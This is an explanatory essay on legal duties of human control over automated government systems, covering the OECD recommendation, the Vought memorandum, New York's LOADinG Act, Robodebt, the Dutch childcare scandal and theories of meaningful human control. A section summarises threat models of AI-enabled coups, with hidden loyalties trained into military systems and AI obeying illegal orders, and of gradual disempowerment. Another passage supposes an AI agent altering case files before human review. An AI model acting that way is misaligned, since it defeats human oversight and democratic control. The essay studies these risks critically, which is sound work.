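# Enforceable legal requirements for human control over automated systems, and their democratic safeguards

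## What makes a requirement of human control legally enforceable?

Many laws, treaties and policy documents require people to stay in control of automated systems, meaning software that makes or shapes decisions or takes actions. These texts often use similar wording, but their legal effect varies widely. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a widely adopted text from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, was revised in 2024. The current version calls on those who run AI to provide "capacity for human agency and oversight" and, where appropriate, a way to override or retire a system that risks undue harm. A woman whose rent assistance stops because a government computer has misread her income can quote these provisions to the agency but cannot force it to follow them, because OECD recommendations are not legally binding.

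A requirement is legally enforceable when someone can take a breach of it to a court, tribunal or regulator and obtain an order. Some demands for human control do not meet that test, even though they use the word "must". *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum issued in April 2025 by the director of the White House budget office, instructs federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI. That category normally includes decisions on whether a person keeps a benefit. A footnote to the memorandum disclaims any "rights or obligations for the public".

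### What counts as an automated system

A welfare agency might use three pieces of software. The first is a benefits calculator that applies rules programmers have copied from the regulations. For example, if monthly income passes a limit, the payment drops by a set amount. The calculator doesn't learn from data, and anyone with the rules and the claimant's figures can redo the calculation by hand. The second is a machine-learning program that finds patterns in thousands of old cases and uses them to estimate how likely it is that the agency is overpaying a given claimant. It produces a risk score, such as 0.83, and often nobody can explain why the claimant got that score. The third and newest is an AI agent, typically a large language model with access to other software. Given a goal such as clearing the backlog of income reviews, it works out its own steps. It opens files, writes to employers,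 updates records and may send the notice that stops a payment.

A law that applies only to "AI" may not cover simple rule-based systems. The OECD definition covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and lawyers can argue about whether a plain set of rules infers anything. Vought's memorandum explicitly excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that people have written. By contrast, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, treats decision systems alike whether or not they use AI. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) also covered both kinds, defined as "predefined rules or machine learning algorithms". The broader definition is better for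 a duty owed to claimants, because a miscoded income rule can stop their rent money just as a bad prediction can.

### Democratic and republican values

Texts on human control often appeal to democratic values. In democracy at its simplest, voters authorise public power and those who use it answer to voters. The legislature sets the income limit, a minister answers for how the agency applies it, and voters can remove both. *Beyond Individual Accountability* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2024) turns this idea into three minimum conditions for a state's use of AI. The government must be open about what AI it uses, it must act under validly enacted laws that voters can influence through fair elections, and an authority independent of the executive must supervise it.

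The republican idea comes from an old tradition of political thought about freedom, unrelated to the American party, that the philosopher Philip Pettit revived. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, takes from Pettit the definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard illustration of a slave whose well-meaning master leaves him alone. Republicans say the slave is not free at all, because the master could whip him at any time, whereas he would be fairly free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes. Their remedy is to make the master "less of a master", not a nicer one. The entry's 2003 version opens with an example closer to the welfare office, a person whose welfare depends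 on other people's decision and who has "no come-back" against it.

The people who run a benevolent system can therefore still dominate those subject to it. Suppose the agency's risk score is accurate and errs on the generous side, and no claimant has wrongly lost a payment all year. If the agency can lower the threshold without notice, and claimants could not find out or appeal, they are still at the agency's mercy. *Friendly AI will still be our master* extends the argument to superintelligent machines: "Benevolence is not enough" if the machine could interfere without reference to human interests.

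Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that automation can also reduce domination, because software has no will of its own or bad moods and removes the official's discretion. This is persuasive for the benefits calculator, since a spiteful caseworker has little influence over an amount set by a fixed rule. But Sparks and Jayaram add that citizens must have equal influence over those who run the software, or it may simply transmit its makers' will. That condition is close to what a legal duty of human control tries to secure.

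Two philosophical disagreements affect how these requirements are drafted. The first is about what makes power arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a procedural account, on which power is not arbitrary if effective rules that everyone knows reliably control it, from a democratic account, on which the people concerned must control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A calculator with published rules could satisfy the procedural account even if claimants had no say in those rules. The second disagreement is about whether non-domination is a separate value from security against interference. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer say it is not. If they are right, a law could simply cap the error rate, and a right to challenge decisions would matter only for reducing errors. Pettit replies that a person with a reliably kind master is secure but still has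 a master. Anyone who accepts this reply will want a right to challenge decisions even when the error rate is very low.

### Six elements of an enforceable duty

A duty of human control gives a claimant recourse only if it has six elements: a named duty-holder, a testable standard, evidence the duty-holder is required to keep, someone with standing, a body with the power to act, and a remedy.

The duty must fall on a person or an organisation, since software cannot pay damages or obey an order. Naming who holds the duty also stops the agency, the software company and the contractor from blaming each other. The New York State Senate addressed this by binding state agencies and "any entity acting on behalf of such agency".

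A standard is testable if a judge can decide from the facts whether someone breached it. Vought required oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", which leaves most of the judgement to the agency. The New York act defined "meaningful human review" as review by people who understand the system's risks and limits, have training in its use, and have authority to approve, deny or modify the decision. A court can establish whether a caseworker had that training and authority. Formal authority may still provide little control. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) illustrates this with central banks, whose independence is tolerable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. An override that people lack the practical capacity to use offers no such assurance, and this problem grows as systems become more capable.

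A claimant needs evidence from the agency because she cannot observe how it handled her case. If nobody had to record who reviewed her file, she cannot prove that nobody did. She also needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. Without it, nobody has to hear her case, even if she has full records of the breach. The body that hears it must be able to demand documents and make decisions that bind the agency. The remedy is what that body can order, such as annulment of the decision, back payment, a fine or a halt to the system.

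The texts introduced so far compare as follows.

| Element | OECD recommendation | Vought memorandum | New York State Senate act, as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | "AI actors", according to their roles | Federal agencies | State agencies and anyone acting for them |
| Testable standard | Oversight appropriate to the context | Oversight "suitable" for the use | Training, understanding and authority to change the decision |
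| Evidence | Traceable data, processes and decisions | Impact assessments; public summaries of waivers | Signed impact assessments, public apart from redactions |
| Standing | None | None; a footnote disclaims public rights | Not stated |
| Body with power to act | None | Budget office can call for reports | None named; assessments go to the governor and legislative leaders |
| Remedy | None | Agency must stop non-compliant uses; human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Agency must stop using a system if an assessment finds biased outcomes |

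The New York text sets by far the strongest standard of these, but its provisions are weak where a claimant would need to enforce it. Its impact assessments describe the system and would not show whether anyone read her file. Its one explicit sanction depends on an assessment that the agency itself carries out or commissions. The text doesn't address standing, the right to bring a case, but a claimant may still be able to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. She would then have to convince the court that she has standing, which a better text would have granted her.

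### Redrafting a clause

The clause "AI must remain under human control", of the kind that appears in declarations and party manifestos, lacks all six elements of an enforceable requirement. Its grammatical subject is a technology, so nobody owes the duty. "Control" could mean a caseworker who studies every file or an engineer who could in principle shut the system down. The clause requires no records, gives nobody a right to complain, names no court or regulator, and sets no consequence for a breach. The word "AI" may also exclude the benefits calculator.

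For a decision to stop a welfare payment, a version with all six might read:

1. The Welfare Agency must not stop, suspend or reduce a payment on the basis of output from an automated system unless a caseworker has first decided that it should. "Automated system" includes software that only applies fixed rules. The Agency owes this duty even if a contractor supplies or runs the system.
2. The caseworker must have training in the system's known errors, must read the claimant's file and any reply from the claimant, must have authority to continue the payment without a superior's approval, and must give reasons that do not consist of the system's output.
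3. The Agency must record the output, the version of the system, the documents the caseworker opened, the decision and the reasons. It must keep the record for six years and send the claimant a copy with the notice. If the record is missing, the Tribunal must presume that no caseworker made the decision.
4. The claimant, or an organisation acting with the claimant's consent, may bring a complaint.
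5. The Social Security Tribunal hears complaints. It may order the Agency to produce documents and to continue the payment until it rules.
6. A decision in breach of this section has no effect, and the Agency must repay the arrears with interest. If the same fault affects other claimants, the Tribunal may order the Agency to stop using the system for these decisions until it has corrected the fault.

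Enforceability depends mostly on the details. The presumption in paragraph 3 shifts the burden of proof to the only party that can keep the record. Without the word "suspend", an agency could put every payment on hold indefinitely and claim that it had stopped none of them.

The clause also affects the agency's three systems differently. The caseworker can check the calculator's sum but not the risk score, which is why paragraph 2 requires reasons beyond the output. "The score was 0.83" does not explain why a family should lose its income. The clause does not govern what the AI agent does before it proposes stopping the payment, and by then it may have written to an employer and altered the file the caseworker is about to read. A legislature that expects agencies to use such software would have to decide which of its actions need a person's approval, and require a log of the rest.

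The redraft gives the claimant a way to have someone outside the agency examine what happened, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. The EDPS warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and a caseworker with two hundred files a day could probably satisfy paragraph 2 on paper. The redraft also costs money and slows the agency down, including in the many cases where the software was right.

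### Where such a duty can come from

Constitutions, statutes and administrative law can all impose this kind of duty. A constitution ranks above ordinary legislation and is usually hard to amend, and in many countries courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with it. Its wording tends to be general, so judges must set the testable standard. A statute can spell out all six elements, as the redraft does, but a later legislature can repeal it. Administrative law consists of rules, some made by judges, on how public agencies must make decisions. It may require a fair hearing or reasons for a decision even where no statute mentions software.

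A treaty binds the states that join it. Whether an individual can rely on it depends on the treaty and on the law of her own country. A contract binds its parties, so an agency can oblige a software company to keep logs and build in an override, but the claimant is normally not a party and so cannot sue on the contract. Legislatures can still use contracts to require human control. The New York State Senate act barred agencies from authorising the purchase of a covered system without meaningful human review.

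Unlike breaking any of these, breaking a voluntary principle has no legal consequence by itself. Under the OECD's rules, its Decisions bind every member that does not abstain and its international agreements bind their parties, while a Recommendation is a "political commitment" that carries an expectation of best efforts. Voluntary texts still influence binding law. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their legislation, regulation or guidance. The Vought memorandum falls between binding law and voluntary principles. It is an order within the executive branch that binds the officials who receive it, but members of the public cannot invoke it. An incoming administration can also withdraw such an order without a vote in Congress, and this one replaced an earlier memorandum on the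 same subject.

Statutes are more secure than that, but only once they are in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's LOADinG Act in December 2024, and its human-review duty was due to take effect a year later. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act amended* reported that on 14 February 2025 she signed an amendment removing the duty. A second act restored a form of it in December 2025, and another amendment removed it again in February 2026. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a think tank's critique of the legislation's job protections, traces this sequence and finds that the review requirements never bound an agency. The job protections, which bar agencies from transferring public employees' existing duties to an AI system, survived both amendments and now cover most of the state's public employers.

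## How do automated systems weaken democratic accountability?

Voters can hold a government to account for its benefits office only if the legislature made the rules the office applies, the office explains its decisions well enough for a court to test them, and someone with real power over the outcome answers for mistakes. Governments also depend on many people to carry out and fund their orders, and those people can refuse. Automation can weaken all four of these checks. Courts and inquiries have documented damage to the first three in several countries, but the claim that governments will stop needing people is still mostly a forecast.

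### Policy made in code and contracts

Statutes use ordinary language and software needs exact instructions, so someone has to decide what counts as income, what the program does when a date is missing, and which of two overlapping rules prevails. Programmers often make these choices, each of which can change who gets paid. An American agency must normally publish a draft of a binding rule and consider public comments before issuing it. Danielle Citron, a law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers who mistranslate a policy bypass this procedure, because their code then works as a new rule.

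*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how Colorado's benefits system used more than 900 rules that had never gone through public comment. The system ended public health insurance for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. It denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law, and required caseworkers to ask applicants whether they were "beggars".

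Agencies can also change policy by buying software. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, whose work Calo and Citron discuss, call this "procurement as policy". When an agency buys a machine-learning system whose design settles a question that officials used to decide, it makes the change through a purchasing decision, which outsiders find harder to review than a regulation. Government programmers can misread a statute as easily as contractors can, and a 2020 survey by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues found that US federal agencies had built 53% of their AI applications in-house.

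Legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies are supposed to have expertise and adapt to circumstances. Calo and Citron argue that an agency gives up both when it relies on a system its own officials can't explain, which they consider a deeper problem than individual errors. When Arkansas was sued over automated cuts to home care, officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. However, most of the article's examples come from lawsuits against state agencies, and Calo and Citron acknowledge that they assume federal agencies are similar. These cases also can't show how common the problem is, because lawsuits tend to involve systems that have failed.

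### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australian law bases benefits such as unemployment and student payments on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme used average earnings instead. Its software took a person's annual pay from tax records and spread it evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year. It then compared the result with the fortnightly earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why or risk owing a debt.

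Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. She correctly reports that she has no income. If the software spreads her pay over the full year, it assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been entitled to only $50 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a false debt of $5,850.

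Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay doesn't vary, and few people on benefits have steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar, analysed official data for the later Royal Commission and summarised his results in Austaxpolicy. Among recipients with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments and between 5% and 10% of those on parenting payments had a stable income across the year.

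The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out how the method was applied to Deanna Amato. She had worked full-time in the first part of the year to June 2012, then became a student and received benefits in the last three months. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, divided her annual pay of $24,811 by 366 days and multiplied by 14. It replaced the income she had reported for each fortnight with the result, $949.05. This produced a debt of $2,924.28, to which the Department added a penalty of $291.10. It wrote to an address she had left in 2014, and in September 2018 it took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. She learned of the debt from her accountant the following January. When she complained, the Department corrected a date after an internal quality check but kept the averaging. It asked her employer and her bank for the real figures only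 after she sued. It had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others.

Amato's case had a human in the loop, meaning that no decision took effect until a person acted on it. A compliance officer checked her file, phoned her twice and decided that she owed the money. But the instructions barred the officer from using the correct income figures Amato had reported earlier unless she verified them in conversation. If nobody answered the phone, the officer was to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough.

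Parliament had not voted for this averaging method. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment, quotes the Royal Commission's account of how the government adopted it. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet approved the proposal, and the government used averaging without the statutory amendment needed to make it lawful.

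### One error repeated at scale

A caseworker who misunderstands an income rule harms only the people whose cases she handles, and a colleague who decides similar cases correctly may notice the difference. Software applies the same mistake to everyone, so there are no inconsistent results to reveal it. According to Beach, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

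Automation also made it easier for the government to raise debts and harder for people to contest them. From July 2016, software took over parts of the work that compliance officers had done by hand, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) reported the Ombudsman's finding that complex fact-finding had moved from the Department to the individual. Someone who had kept no payslips from a café job six years earlier now had to disprove the government's calculation.

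Individual appeals did not stop the scheme. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the government kept using it against other people. Amato's lawsuit challenged the method. Her lawyers served their arguments on 11 November 2019. Eight days later, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), news came that the Department would stop raising debts from averaging alone. On 25 November the government conceded that her debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund were all unlawful.

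Compensation took much longer. A class action settled in 2021 for $112 million on top of refunds. Documents that the Royal Commission later made public led two class members to seek an appeal, and the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, including $475 million in compensation. The court approved this in June 2026. Claimants can choose an individual assessment or a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of payments for individually assessed claims, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

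### Missing reasons and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amato's lawyers could reconstruct her debt because averaging is simple arithmetic. When an agency acts on a score that nobody can explain, as happened to Dutch parents for years, the citizen doesn't know which fact to dispute, and a court can't examine why the agency picked that person.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the final amount later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for checking. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that the official received no explanation of why a score was high. Officials therefore could not explain the scores to parents, and many parents who asked what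 they had done wrong never found out.

The penalties came from human decisions and the law. The tax authority read the statute as requiring it to reclaim a full year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, even if a parent had failed to account for only a small part of the childcare costs. It also labelled many parents grossly negligent and refused them an ordinary repayment plan. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

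A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws gradually exposed the practice. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

About 69,500 parents had asked for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications. The government put total compensation at more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, in answers that the Dutch senate published in March (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400, which implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims. Claims for additional damage were still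 arriving in 2026, with 286 more in April and May, according to a later government letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen.

The model was only one cause of the harm. The ombudsman's 2017 report, which helped bring the affair to public attention, concerned 232 families whom human fraud investigators had targeted. The harsh reading of the statute would have ruined people however the authority had selected them. The model made the selection appear objective and removed the step at which an official would have had to explain why a particular family was under suspicion.

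### Who takes the blame

When a machine does the routine work and a person with little practical control is formally in charge, that person can take the blame for the machine's failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, while the human operator protects the reputation of the technology. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had left them little chance to practise. Much of the public discussion then centred on the pilots' errors. The compliance officer who signed off Amato's debt, for example, would have been similarly easy to blame.

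The blame for Robodebt did not fall on junior staff, and for several years it hardly fell on anyone. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He added that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

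The Royal Commission's documents weakened that reading. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and cleared the other four of corruption. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one of the two had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Taxpayers are funding the compensation.

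Software did not cause these human deceptions, but automation had divided the decision into parts small enough for everyone involved to blame someone or something else. Cabinet had approved a proposal that didn't mention averaging, compliance officers followed written instructions, and a claimant who stayed silent appeared to have accepted the debt.

Political responsibility was no clearer. Bill Shorten (2021), then an Australian opposition politician, contrasted the Dutch cabinet's resignation with the absence of any sanction for Australian ministers. This contrast overstates Dutch accountability, because the cabinet resigned two months before a scheduled election, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte won that election and formed another government.

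### Are human officials easier to hold to account?

Human decisions can be just as arbitrary. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared how often American immigration judges granted asylum. In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. No one can rerun a judge's reasoning to find out what made the difference, and a prejudiced official can write down a respectable reason in place of the real one.

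Software can leave a better record. The agreed facts in Amato's case give the formula, the inputs and the minute the officer acted, so anyone with a calculator can repeat the sum. Citron points out that checking an agency's software is expensive at the start but benefits everyone whose case later goes through it. Nathalie Smuha, in her introduction to *Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a book critical of governments' reliance on algorithms, accepts that algorithms can save money and improve productivity. Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt the technology where it adds to their expertise.

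This advantage depends on the kind of system and how it is designed. Many of the benefits systems Citron studied had no audit trail, so nobody could find out why they had cut a payment. Governments are also moving towards software that is harder to check than a fixed formula. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that the federal agencies it studied listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 the year before. A language model can give different answers when run twice on the same file, and the explanation it writes may not describe what produced the answer.

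A person is not always easier to hold to account than a program. The argument for extra legal duties rests more on scale, because one caseworker could not have raised 433,000 debts.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Officials and soldiers sometimes protect democracy by carrying out orders halfheartedly. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within hours, its members got inside and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the speed of that vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

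*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove a safeguard of democracy, which is that anyone trying to seize power needs many other people to cooperate. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else.

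If a seizure of power needs 500 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it, the chance that nobody stops it is under 1%. If it needs only 20 people, that chance is about 82%. Real refusals are not independent, since people watch what their colleagues do, but a plot that needs fewer people still has fewer points at which it can fail.

The argument that AI could make coups easier by replacing people who might refuse to take part depends on several conditions. AI must match or surpass leading human experts in fields such as strategy, cyber operations and weapons development. Governments must give it jobs in which human refusal now matters, including the use of physical force. The systems must obey whoever controls them, even when an order is plainly illegal, and opponents must lack comparable systems. History supports the premise that coups need cooperation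 and can fail without it. The rest of the argument is a forecast, and no known army could yet occupy a parliament without soldiers.

There are good reasons to doubt that such a coup is likely. Armed forces have their own reasons to be wary of weapons that one person controls, rival institutions will have AI too, and developers could build systems that refuse unlawful orders. A coup also succeeds partly because people expect it to, and machines cannot guarantee that they will. These reasons are weaker if one faction gets far ahead of the others in AI, or if governments automate their security forces before anyone has settled whose orders the machines should refuse.

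### Institutions that need citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that citizens could also lose influence without a coup. States respond to citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of that work, strikes no longer cause much disruption and tax revenue no longer depends on a productive population. Elections may continue, but rulers have less to lose by ignoring or weakening them. People could lose influence over the economy and culture in the same way, and these effects would reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer need employees could use their wealth to press for laws that suit them.

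This account assumes that AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all work, and that organisations and states that hold back from using it lose out to competitors. The outcome could come about without anyone planning it or any AI system disobeying people. The account's most disputed premise is that governments look after their citizens largely because governments need those citizens.

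Oil-rich states offer a partial test, since a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such general tendency. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its people.

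Pensioners are another awkward case for Kulveit and colleagues' theory. They do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A defender of the theory could reply that pensioners live among working people who pay for their pensions and expect to grow old themselves. We don't know whether the vote would protect people if the state needed almost nobody's work, because no society has been in that position.

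## When is human control meaningful?

A compliance officer approved Deanna Amato's debt under instructions that kept the officer from relying on the correct figures. People who want to prevent such empty approvals usually call for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where its first users were thinking of missile operators rather than caseworkers.

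### From weapons to general use

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harmful weapons. In March 2013 a defence minister told the UK Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that this was not enough, because even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human who sets some parameters of its mission. The group called for meaningful human control over each attack, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the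 information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

The group Article 36 (2014) gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. Nothing fires unless that person presses the button, but they have no basis for refusing. The group wanted control to be "meaningful not formulaic".

Diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in UN weapons talks, and it soon spread. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, notes its use in many other contexts. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, treat it as a principle for AI governance in general, but one that still lacks an agreed definition.

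### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt at a definition comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two necessary conditions for control over a machine.

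Tracking requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This means the system would have behaved differently if the relevant reasons or facts had been different. Good results on past cases don't prove this. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

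Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The second is that others "may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of those effects and that person's own role.

A benefits calculator could meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it applies the income rules correctly, including the hardship exceptions, and changes its result whenever a relevant fact changes. The contractor's programmers know exactly how it works but believe that only the agency is responsible for its decisions. The agency's officials know they are responsible, but the contractor keeps the code secret and they overestimate what the calculator can do. The payments are correct, but nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility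 for it. If the legislature changes the rules or an error appears, each side will expect the other to notice.

The reverse case would be an income-averaging scheme like Robodebt run by a senior official who understands the formula, knows that it creates false debts for people with irregular earnings, and accepts that she will have to answer for them. The scheme therefore meets the tracing condition. But entitlement legally depends on fortnightly earnings, which the software does not use. If a claimant had earned the same annual total in a different pattern, the software would have produced the same result even though the claimant's entitlement would have changed.

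That verdict assumes that the legislature's reasons are the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. In their example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and they count the weapon as tracking because it responds to the commander's own, wrong reasons. By the same logic, an averaging scheme might track the reasons of a minister who only wanted to recover money. Veluwenkamp disagrees. As *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view, the system must respond to considerations that really count for or against an action, not just to whatever moves the person in charge. A court reviewing a public agency can usually avoid this dispute because the statute specifies which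 facts matter.

### In the loop, on the loop and overseeing

Engineers and lawyers often describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead distinguish these positions by the person's causal role. A human in the loop is constitutive, which means that the process can't produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, which means that the system produces decisions by default and the person can prevent or change them.

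Suppose an AI agent is reviewing claimants' incomes. If it drafts a notice stopping a payment and waits for a caseworker's approval, the caseworker is in the loop. If it sends the notice at midnight unless the caseworker cancels it, the caseworker is on the loop. The caseworker's role also depends on which decision is being considered, since a caseworker who approves every notice may have no part in the agent's choice of whom to investigate.

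A person on the loop might set limits before the agent starts work, watch it live and cancel a notice before it goes out, or read last week's logs and change the settings. Only live supervision lets that person intervene for a particular claimant whose payment is about to stop.

Human oversight adds a standard of quality. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A person can approve every decision without meeting this standard. For example, a caseworker who clicks "approve" on each notice the agent drafts is a necessary cause of every decision, because no payment stops without the click. But the caseworker would also have approved the notices if the agent had drafted them for different people, so the clicks determine when payments stop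 but don't influence whose payments stop.

Baum and Laux conclude that a real ability to intervene, which is how they read the EU AI Act's oversight duty, may protect people better than compulsory approval. They also warn that someone who helps run a process may lack the distance to oversee it, and suggest that a person outside the process should review patterns across many cases. Compulsory approval does have one advantage for claimants, because it prevents an agent from stopping payments while the caseworker is ill.

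*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the metaphor of a "human in the loop". A loop makes sense for a remotely operated robot, whose sensors send information to an operator and whose motors receive commands in return, but most decision systems have no such return path. The paper argues that the phrase now serves mainly to reassure people, and calls this humanwashing, after the "greenwashing" of companies that exaggerate their environmental record. Laws can encourage humanwashing when a safeguard applies only to solely automated decisions, because an agency then has a reason to add a person to the process and say little about what that person does.

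Wilson and colleagues don't measure how common humanwashing is, but they propose surveys and fieldwork to study what people in these jobs actually do. Precise definitions like Baum and Laux's address part of their complaint by stating what would happen without the person, but a definition can't show that the person improves anything. A buyer or a court needs evidence of that, and a supplier who advertises a human in the loop should be able to produce it.

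### What the person is there to do

Whether an official has enough control depends on what the official is supposed to achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine jobs that a legislature might have in mind. The most obvious is correction, which covers factual errors, unusual circumstances and bias. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused claimants of fraud and, if they didn't reply, began taking their tax refunds and wages. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. An error rate of 44% is still a poor result for a safeguard, and the gap between the two rates doesn't measure exactly what review achieved, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others.

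The other eight jobs have less to do with accuracy:

- resilience: taking over, or shutting the system down, in an emergency;
- justification: giving reasons that make the decision legitimate;
- dignity: making sure that a person, and not only a machine, deals with the claimant;
- accountability: bearing liability or censure;
- standing in: serving as proof that someone has done something, or representing human values;
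- friction: slowing decisions down;
- "warm body" work: keeping a human job in existence;
- interface: helping people to use the system.

One official can do several of these jobs, but the jobs may conflict. An official who slows down the sending of notices but catches no errors has succeeded at friction but failed at correction. If a statute requires "human involvement" without saying why, an agency can defend almost any arrangement by claiming that whatever job its staff happen to do is the one the statute requires.

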